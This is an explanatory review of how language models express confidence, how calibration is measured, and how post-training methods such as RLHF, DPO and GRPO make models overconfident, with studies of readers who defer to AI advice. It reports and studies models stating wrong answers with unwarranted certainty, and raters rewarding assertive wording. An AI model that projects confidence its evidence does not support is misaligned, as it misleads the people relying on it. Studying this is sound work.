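# How confident AI models sound and how well their claims are supported

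## What it means for confidence to match the evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Nearly every sentence they produce conveys some degree of certainty, called its expressed confidence, through a percentage, a word like "probably" or the lack of any such qualifier. Researchers ask whether expressed confidence matches the support for the claim, and whether the process of turning a raw model into a helpful assistant makes the match worse.

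Take a claim from intensive-care medicine. A model could word it in any of these ways:

- Keeping blood sugar in a tight range with insulin may reduce deaths among critically ill patients.
- Keeping blood sugar in a tight range with insulin reduces deaths among critically ill patients.
- There is no doubt that keeping blood sugar in a tight range with insulin reduces deaths among critically ill patients.

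The three sentences rest on the same evidence, which at the start of 2008 came mostly from one hospital in Leuven, Belgium. *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients* reports that deaths among surgical patients in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6% in a 2001 trial there. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* reports that a second trial at the same hospital, in 1,200 non-surgical patients, found no fall in deaths. In *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients*, Treggiari, Karir and colleagues (2008) used the hedged wording "may reduce mortality and morbidity". They noted that only one randomised trial had shown unequivocal benefit, mostly in people recovering from heart surgery.

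Wording changes what readers take away even when the content stays the same. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point slider, read an AI reply in a hedged, plain or emphatic tone, and then rate them again. Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged replies, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Compared with hedged replies, only plain replies made people significantly more likely to switch sides. Plain wording was also the default, as the researchers noticed that the model used no hedges unless it was prompted to include them. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so the result doesn't show that this persuasion caused harm.

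### Three carriers of confidence

Researchers look for a model's confidence in its answer probability, its stated confidence and its assertiveness, and these often disagree.

Answer probability comes from the way a model generates text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Readers normally do not see these numbers. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale the probabilities of the four option letters so that they add up to one, and take the largest as the model's confidence. If A, B, C and D receive 0.42, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07, the total is 0.70 and the confidence in A is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.6. The measure is less clear for open questions, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris",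 "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", divide the probability among them. Terranova and colleagues conclude that in free text the number reflects fluency more than confidence.

Stated confidence is a number, such as "73%", or a fixed category that the model gives when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this rating like any other text, and a stated number need not equal the probability the model assigns to its answer.

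Assertiveness is how certain the wording sounds to a reader, whether or not it includes a number. It can vary between claims in the same reply. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The paper scores the two claims separately because only the first is decisive. Researchers often have a second model rate the assertiveness of each statement from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (no room for doubt), as in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

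Such scores are more precise than the impressions they represent. When Terranova and colleagues asked crowdworkers for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase might convey, the English-speaking raters gave ranges about 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. Researchers also disagree on where hedging starts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) counts "likely" and "suggests" as neutral, whereas the neutral replies in Wu and colleagues' experiment had no such markers.

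An AI's confidence can differ greatly depending on where it is measured. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied games in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The probabilities behind the AI's chosen actions averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the placements were right. When the researchers separately asked for a probability for each candidate piece, those probabilities were much closer to the actual accuracy. The AI's ordinary messages conveyed little of this doubt. Depending on the model, it asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of turns.

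Terranova and colleagues found the opposite ranking on multiple-choice questions. Across 23 open models, answer probability matched accuracy best, followed by hedged wording and then stated percentages. So none of the three is the most reliable in general, and a finding about one does not transfer to the others. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) supports that caution with its finding that, across 30 models, the confidence they reported for individual answers was only weakly associated with their underlying probabilities.

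### Three yardsticks

Whichever signal of confidence researchers choose, they also have to decide what it should match. Usually they choose truth. They check claims against an answer key, and confidence should be high for the correct claims and low for the rest.

A model's stated confidence can also be compared with its internal confidence, and when the two match, the expression is called faithful. Researchers often estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the new answers agree with the original one. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain that "I am confident" should tell a user that the model would probably give the same answer again. A model that gives the same wrong birth year in nineteen tries out of twenty, and states it without hedging, is faithful in this sense.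 Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and only more knowledge can remove them.

The remaining yardstick is evidential support, or how strongly the available evidence backs a claim. It differs from truth because good evidence can support a false claim, as it did with insulin. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that in 2007 and 2008 two American medical associations recommended tight glucose control for the critically ill, citing "grade A evidence". In 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial reported on 6,104 patients and found significantly more deaths under tight control, according to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*. An adviser who had stated the claim plainly in 2008 would have matched the official rating of the evidence and been wrong. One can object that the rating was too generous, given how much of the evidence depended on a single hospital, and in that case Treggiari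 and colleagues' hedge was more appropriate.

The case for beta-blockers after a heart attack is less settled, with a broader base of early trials. These drugs have been routine since the 1980s because early randomised trials found a large reduction in deaths. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* points out that those trials predate statins and modern ways of reopening arteries. In 2024 the REDUCE-AMI trial found no reduction in deaths or repeat heart attacks among patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should change, but also reports a pooled analysis of two Scandinavian trials in which a broader set of bad outcomes fell by 15%. The old trials may have been sound for the patients of their day but may not support the same conclusion about today's patients, and a model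 that learned mostly from decades of textbooks could easily miss the change.

Reversals of this sort are common enough to matter. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials and identified 396 in which an established practice turned out no better than an earlier or lesser one. These were 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested practices already in use. The 24% is not the failure rate of well-supported claims, since journals favour striking results and some of the practices, such as compression stockings after a stroke, had entered guidelines without trials in the relevant patients.

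Claims can also be true without support. If a model correctly guesses an obscure birth year, its answer counts as right even though it had no grounds for sounding sure.

### Measuring the match

Most of the research uses the answer key, and a handful of statistics recur. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the claims given 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, P(right | confidence = c) = c for every level c. Suppose a model gives these ten invented answers, six of them right:

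| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

If the model were perfectly calibrated, the last column would contain only zeros. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. Average confidence is (4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.74 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 14 percentage points. This figure changes with the difficulty of the questions, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

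The two underconfident answers in the bottom row cancel part of the excess above them. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the cancelling by ignoring the sign. It sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group k by its number of answers nₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

For the ten answers, that is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18.

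A low ECE does not mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 0.6 to everything and is right 60% of the time: its calibration is perfect, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Discrimination captures what is missing. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one:

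AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, counting each tie as half, so AUROC is 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues find that models typically score 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

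The Brier score reflects calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The ten answers score 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 a respondent would get by putting 50% on every answer. The one wrong answer given 0.95 confidence accounts for more than a third of the total.

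The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that respondents get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting q brings an expected penalty of 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Claiming 0.9 instead raises it to 0.33. The log score, a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. The absolute distance |q − y|, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is not proper. Its expected value is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1, so a respondent who is 60% sure gets the best expected score by claiming certainty.

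All these formulas require an answer key. To test faithful expression, researchers replace the key with a measure of how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. To test whether confidence matches the evidence, they need a rating of the evidence, such as the scales from high to very low used in medicine. Far fewer studies have such a rating.

### What readers do with a ready answer

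People who rely on a model adopt its errors and can also adopt its certainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

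In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time with it. In the conditions without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, so the advice must also have led some people to abandon answers they would otherwise have got right. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Those without the AI averaged 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, which is close to calibrated if the scale is read as a percentage. Those with the AI averaged 75.9 but were right 10% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 66 points.

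In another version, participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this at every question. The share of declined answers rose from 2% to 8% among those with AI access, compared with 41% among those who had the same incentive but no AI. Showing the advice automatically rather than on request made little difference.

The advice came as flat statements of fact ("Monica drives a small, colorful vintage Fiat 600"), and the experiments did not vary its wording, so they cannot separate the effect of a confident tone from the effect of having any answer at hand. Poelitz and colleagues did vary the wording, with 210 people who judged recorded turns of the puzzle game. People accepted 78% of the AI's wrong placements when they saw its usual message. That fell to 36% when the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt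 on the wrong turns, while people still accepted 74% of the right placements. But the researchers had placed those hedges themselves, knowing which turns were wrong. When the hedges were instead based on the AI's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions, because that uncertainty identified errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55).

### The kinds of training

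How sure a model sounds depends heavily on its training. The first and largest stage produces a base model. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next at each point more probable. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model had assigned to that token. This is a form of the log score, so the first stage rewards accurate probabilities. But these are probabilities of what text comes next, and a popular misconception can be a very likely continuation.

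Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same penalty to a much smaller collection of example conversations, written by people or by other models. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content. If the examples state facts without hedging, the model will tend to do so too, even on subjects where it has little information.

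Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements instead of example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The assistant then generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Truth and evidence affect this training only to the extent that they influenced the people who compared the answers.

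Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair it raises the probability of the preferred answer W relative to the rejected answer L, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the frozen copy and β for a setting that controls how far the model may move, the penalty is

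−log σ( β × [ log(π(W) / π₀(W)) − log(π(L) / π₀(L)) ] )

The penalty shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, and it never quite reaches zero.

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards uses an automatic test instead of human preferences. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Unless developers add a term for confidence to the reward, a lucky guess stated with full certainty receives the same reward as a careful derivation.

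## How post-training raises the probability models give their answers

If a model's best guess on some class of questions is right 60% of the time, next-word training pushes the probability the model gives that guess towards 60%, while reward training pushes it towards 100%.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider how further training would change a miscalibrated base model. Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a class of questions with two possible answers, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty, using natural logarithms, is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% across the whole class would cut the penalty to 0.673. This adjustment is simple, so further training to reduce the penalty should find it. Nakkiran and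 colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its penalty. They assume, with only partial proof, that training finds all the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They consider multiplying the probability of every response whose probability is above some threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rate at which the penalty changes as s moves away from 1 equals the model's calibration error at that threshold. If the error isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the penalty, so further training could lower it too. But they also show that even a calibrated base model has to make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect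 it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also requires that a model can in effect predict its own answer before it starts writing, because to adjust the probability of ending up at "Paris", it has to shift its probabilities from the first word onwards. This is plausible for a short factual question but much less so for a long calculation. They tested this in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. For each question they drew 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence.

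Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps narrow down the cause. The base version and the version after supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. But when base models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but only a modest share of their attempts reached it.

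OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) plotted GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The probabilities that the base model gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. Researchers still cite the plot, and Kalai and colleagues reprint it, though it covers only one question format and a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Because the plot compares the model only before and after post-training, it doesn't show which step made calibration worse.

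### What maximising reward does to a probability

Reinforcement learning usually balances two aims: a high average reward, and staying close to the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) for the probability after training, r(y) for the reward, and β for the price of moving away from the start. Training then looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

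The solution comes from rearranging this expression. Let

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. So the best choice is π = π*, and the trained probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(r / β).

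Take a question with two possible answers, which the starting model gives 60% and 40%. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and β is 0.25. Then exp(1 / 0.25) = exp(4) ≈ 54.6, and the first answer's new probability is

(0.6 × 54.6) / (0.6 × 54.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 32.76 / 33.16 ≈ 98.8%

This does no harm if the first answer is correct. The model was unsure about a question with a definite answer and now gives the right answer almost every time, so its accuracy has risen along with the probability it gives that answer. If the grader had mistakenly rewarded the second answer, that answer's probability would have risen from 40% to 97.3%. Graders make such mistakes partly because reward models tend to score confident wording highly.

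A grader that makes no mistakes can cause overconfidence too, when a model faces questions it cannot answer reliably. Suppose that, on a large set of questions about obscure towns, the model's first guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess is right the other 40%, and nothing in the questions reveals which are which. Unless the model memorises the towns one by one, it has to treat the questions alike, so training depends on the average reward, which is 0.6 for the first guess and 0.4 for the second. Next-word training would leave the first guess's probability at 60%. Under the formula above, that probability rises to 77% with β at 0.25. With β at 0.05 it reaches 98.8% again, though the guess is still right only 60% of the time. The objective doesn't keep the probability at 60% unless developers add a reward for accurate confidence.

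DPO has the same optimum, with rewards inferred from people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the reward model described earlier needs a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. With β at 0.25, that gap raises the first answer's probability from 60% to 97.8%. Real datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, which DPO treats as a unanimous preference, so no finite reward gap minimizes its loss.

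The formula describes where training would end up on the questions it covers. How far the sharpening spreads to other questions depends on what the network learns, which only experiments can show. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar theoretical argument and then train one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. The supervised result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the training data included the same kind of question used to measure confidence on open-ended tasks. For those tasks, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and read the probability of "Yes". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the log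 penalty calibrates a model when the labels suit that purpose, but weaker evidence about ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the data has no labels for the model's confidence.

### Why GRPO pushes sampled words towards certainty

The reinforcement learning in that experiment was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training with checkable rewards. It works in rounds:

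1. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of every word in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

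If a share m of the group is right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − m) / m) and each wrong one gets −√(m / (1 − m)). With six right answers out of eight, these are +0.58 and −1.73. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't affect that round's update, apart from any penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times is therefore not corrected for it. Larger groups don't help much on very hard questions either. If a model has a 1% chance of getting a problem right, a group of eight contains a right answer only about 8% of the time.

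Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, tracked these quantities while training a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on competition problems. By step 240, the model was giving the words in its answers probabilities close to 100%, whether the answers were right or wrong. One of the two reasons they offer is that all the words in an answer share the same advantage. A right answer raises the probability of each word in it, including arbitrary choices of phrasing, and lowers the probability of words the model happened not to sample. The words in that answer are then more likely to appear in the next round, where their probability can rise again.

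The other reason Zhou and colleagues give is clipping, a safeguard against large changes in probability. The algorithm stops raising a word's probability once it has grown by a set proportion since the last snapshot of the model, and stops lowering it after a similar fall. They argue that this favours increases, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model also pulls reduced probabilities back up. This is the weaker of their two explanations, because clipping and the penalty both limit increases as well as decreases.

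*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) also gives evidence against clipping as the cause, although on a different task. It used GRPO to train models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the log score, a proper scoring rule that should favour honest probabilities, but the models became extremely overconfident. In a toy problem with known odds, they gave every event less likely than not a probability of 1%, the lowest allowed, and every event more likely than not 99%, the highest. Changing the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.001 made almost no difference, whereas removing the division by the standard deviation fixed the overconfidence. When Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on cells, removing that division cut its ECE from 0.29 to 0.04 and left its accuracy at about 67%.

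The reason for this takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the true chance of the event, and suppose the model's stated probabilities cluster around q. The log score pushes q upwards with a force of

p / q − (1 − p) / (1 − q)

which is zero when q = p, as it should be. Within a group, the scores spread out in proportion to 1 / q when the event happens and to 1 / (1 − q) when it does not. Dividing by that spread cancels both denominators, and the force becomes p − (1 − p). For any event with a true chance above 50% this is positive whatever the value of q, so q climbs until it hits the limit. Bereket and Leskovec found that two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by the group's spread, stayed calibrated.

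So reinforcement learning can produce calibrated probabilities when the reward is a proper score and the algorithm does not distort it. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting models, adds that the distortion from GRPO's division can cause overconfidence, but with several possible outcomes it can also flatten the probabilities or move them from one outcome to another. The usual right-or-wrong reward is not a proper score, and the objective favours certainty on the best guess even without this distortion.

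### The Alignment Paradox

In *The Alignment Paradox*, the largest recent comparison of base and post-trained models on factual questions, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 questions to five open base models and the post-trained version of each. They took 12,509 questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and 9,758 from the trivia collection TriviaQA. For each answer, they calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and they called a wrong answer a confident error if this mean was at least 0.95.

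| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The ratios overstate the change in reliability, because the post-trained models also gave many more right answers with high confidence. The share of answers above 0.95 that were wrong is a fairer measure. By the same counts, it was between 2.6% and 3.9% for the base models, about what their probabilities implied, and between 10.5% and 25.6% for the post-trained models. For three of the five post-trained models, about one in four answers above 0.95 was wrong.

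When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers with some randomness, 68% of the confident errors recurred as the same false name. Repeated questioning, the usual way to estimate a model's internal confidence, therefore does little to detect such errors. Among answers above 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

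### How far to trust the numbers

Huang and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. In their main results, Qwen3-8B makes 50 confident errors before post-training and 1,768 after, a ratio of 35.4. In their test of chat formatting, it makes 92 before and 924 after, a ratio of 10.0. The results also differ on whether post-training made the models less accurate. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main results, but in a breakdown by dataset it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. These figures can't come from the same runs. Confident errors rise sharply in both the main results and the formatting test, so post-training does seem to increase them, but the estimate of "10 to 35 times" is unreliable.

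Scoring mistakes are a smaller worry. A program marked an answer right if it contained one of the accepted names for the person or thing in question, so it would count an unlisted nickname as an error. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so few of the confident errors are likely to be scoring mistakes. They did not check the answers that the program marked right or the less confident ones, and both affect the ECE.

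Averaging over tokens matters more, because it makes the score depend on an answer's length and wording. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the first token of a name and nearly 1 to every token after it. If the answer is three tokens long, the average is 0.6^(1/3), or about 0.84, which is below the cut-off. If predictable words around the same name bring the answer to twelve tokens, the average rises to 0.6^(1/12), or about 0.96, and the answer counts as confident even though the model is just as unsure of the name. Extra words can also lower the average when there are many natural ways to phrase them. In one Mistral-7B lineage, the typical wrong answer grew from 3 tokens in the base model to about 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 41 after DPO, while the number of confident errors went from 186 to 13 to 655. Because answer length changed too, these error counts alone don't show how the model's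 certainty changed.

Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open project whose developers released their model after each stage of training. Its answers stayed at around three tokens throughout:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning from checkable rewards | 852 | 13% |

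The probabilities for the first token, which do not depend on length, also became more concentrated at every stage. This effect is smaller than the headline result but more credible. The results also complicate the theory, because the first doubling of the error share came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the log penalty. That penalty calibrates a model to its training examples, which may state facts the model does not know.

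Huang and colleagues also tested whether the confidence came from the chat format, the markers that tell a post-trained model it is in a conversation, by removing the markers and counting confident errors again. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after post-training with the chat format, and 864 without it. The counts were 18, 637 and 108 for LLaMA-3-8B, and 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that changes inside the models account for most of the rise, but their counts do not support this, because only 51%, 15% and 34% of the rise remained under the plain prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways. The base models were given two worked examples and an instruction to answer with just a name, and the plain prompt left out both. Even without the chat format, though, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

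### Inside the network

A language model computes each prediction through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. In roughly the first 85% of the layers, the two leading candidates for the next token had almost equal scores. The gap then widened to more than 4 points within about three layers, and a gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up.

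They take this as where overconfidence arises. But they had selected answers with a final probability of at least 0.95, and any such answer must end with a wide gap. The gap opened at about the same depth for right and wrong answers. The base models' few confident errors settled on their final token at layer 27.9 on average, almost as late as those of the post-trained models (28.4). So these networks seem to settle on answers late in general, and post-training changes how many wrong answers reach such a high probability.

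Simple classifiers using only Mistral-7B's internal activations could tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.81, and they did about as well after ten passes of DPO. The network therefore retains some information about likely errors after its output probabilities stop reflecting it.

### A limit on the margin

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose changes the DPO penalty. Because that penalty never quite reaches zero, it keeps pushing the preferred and the rejected answer apart, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify either. Their version, bounded dynamic margin (BDM), caps the gap. Where the ordinary penalty is −log σ(g), with g for β times the gap, theirs is

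−log σ( min(g, M) ), with M = 3.8 × exp( −H / log V )

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the starting model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls towards 1.4 as its uncertainty approaches the maximum.

At a value of 3.8, the ordinary push has already shrunk to about 2% of its full strength, so the cap should matter only in prolonged training, and the results support this. A post-trained Mistral-7B started with 1,615 confident errors. After one pass through the preference data, it made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the cap, or 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap, or 35.3% fewer, and its accuracy was 43.8% with standard DPO and 47.6% with the cap. The cap made no real difference on Qwen3-8B, where the gap did not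 grow excessively even with standard DPO.

The 35% figure therefore measures protection against heavy overtraining. The capped model kept making about as many confident errors as it did at the start, far more than a base model makes, and its ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes. Methods that don't change the training did little better. Huang and colleagues tried five, including asking the model to reconsider and taking a vote over several samples, and none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors.

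### When the confidence is read

The findings above concern the probability of a finished answer, usually a short one. Models that reason at length produce thousands of tokens before they answer, and their confidence can be informative at one point and misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one set of mathematics problems in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions written by a stronger model. In distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers then measured how concentrated the token probabilities were before, during and after the reasoning.

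Each training method scored highest at one of the three points. Before any reasoning, distillation gave the best indication of which problems the model would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.53 and reinforcement learning 0.32, which is worse than guessing. However, this first measurement depends on a single token, and a model can give a high probability to the first token of a solution it can't complete.

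The supervised model gained most on the hardest problems when the researchers cut off attempts whose confidence dropped during the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, cutting them off raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% with only 30% of the tokens.

Confidence measured after the reasoning was the best guide to correctness in the model trained with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues compared a majority vote over many attempts with a vote among only the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. By the later part of the reasoning, the distilled model had become more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

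This can be true even though Zhou and colleagues found that GRPO drove confidence to nearly 100% on right and wrong answers alike. Li and colleagues tested whether confidence ranks right attempts above wrong ones, which needs only a small difference. If right attempts average 0.99 and wrong ones 0.97, a program can pick out the better attempts, but anyone who reads 0.97 as the chance that an answer is right will be badly misled. Li and colleagues also started with a model that had already been through post-training and tested it only on mathematics, so their comparison doesn't show how the three methods would rank on the factual questions where Huang and colleagues found confident errors.

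## Why graders and reward models favour confident answers

A model can assign an answer a higher probability without wording it more confidently, but other pressures affect the wording directly. People and reward models tend to mark down answers that admit doubt, whether or not the answers are right. Most tests also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile. These problems are separate, since even a perfect scoring rule would not stop raters from disliking hedged answers, and raters who ignored tone could still reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance.

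### What human raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively when doing tasks such as summarising news articles and explaining how to do things. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

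The correlation alone doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings. The cautious instruction told models to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", which changed the content too. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. The error counts are better evidence of tone's effect. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves and compared their counts with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer.

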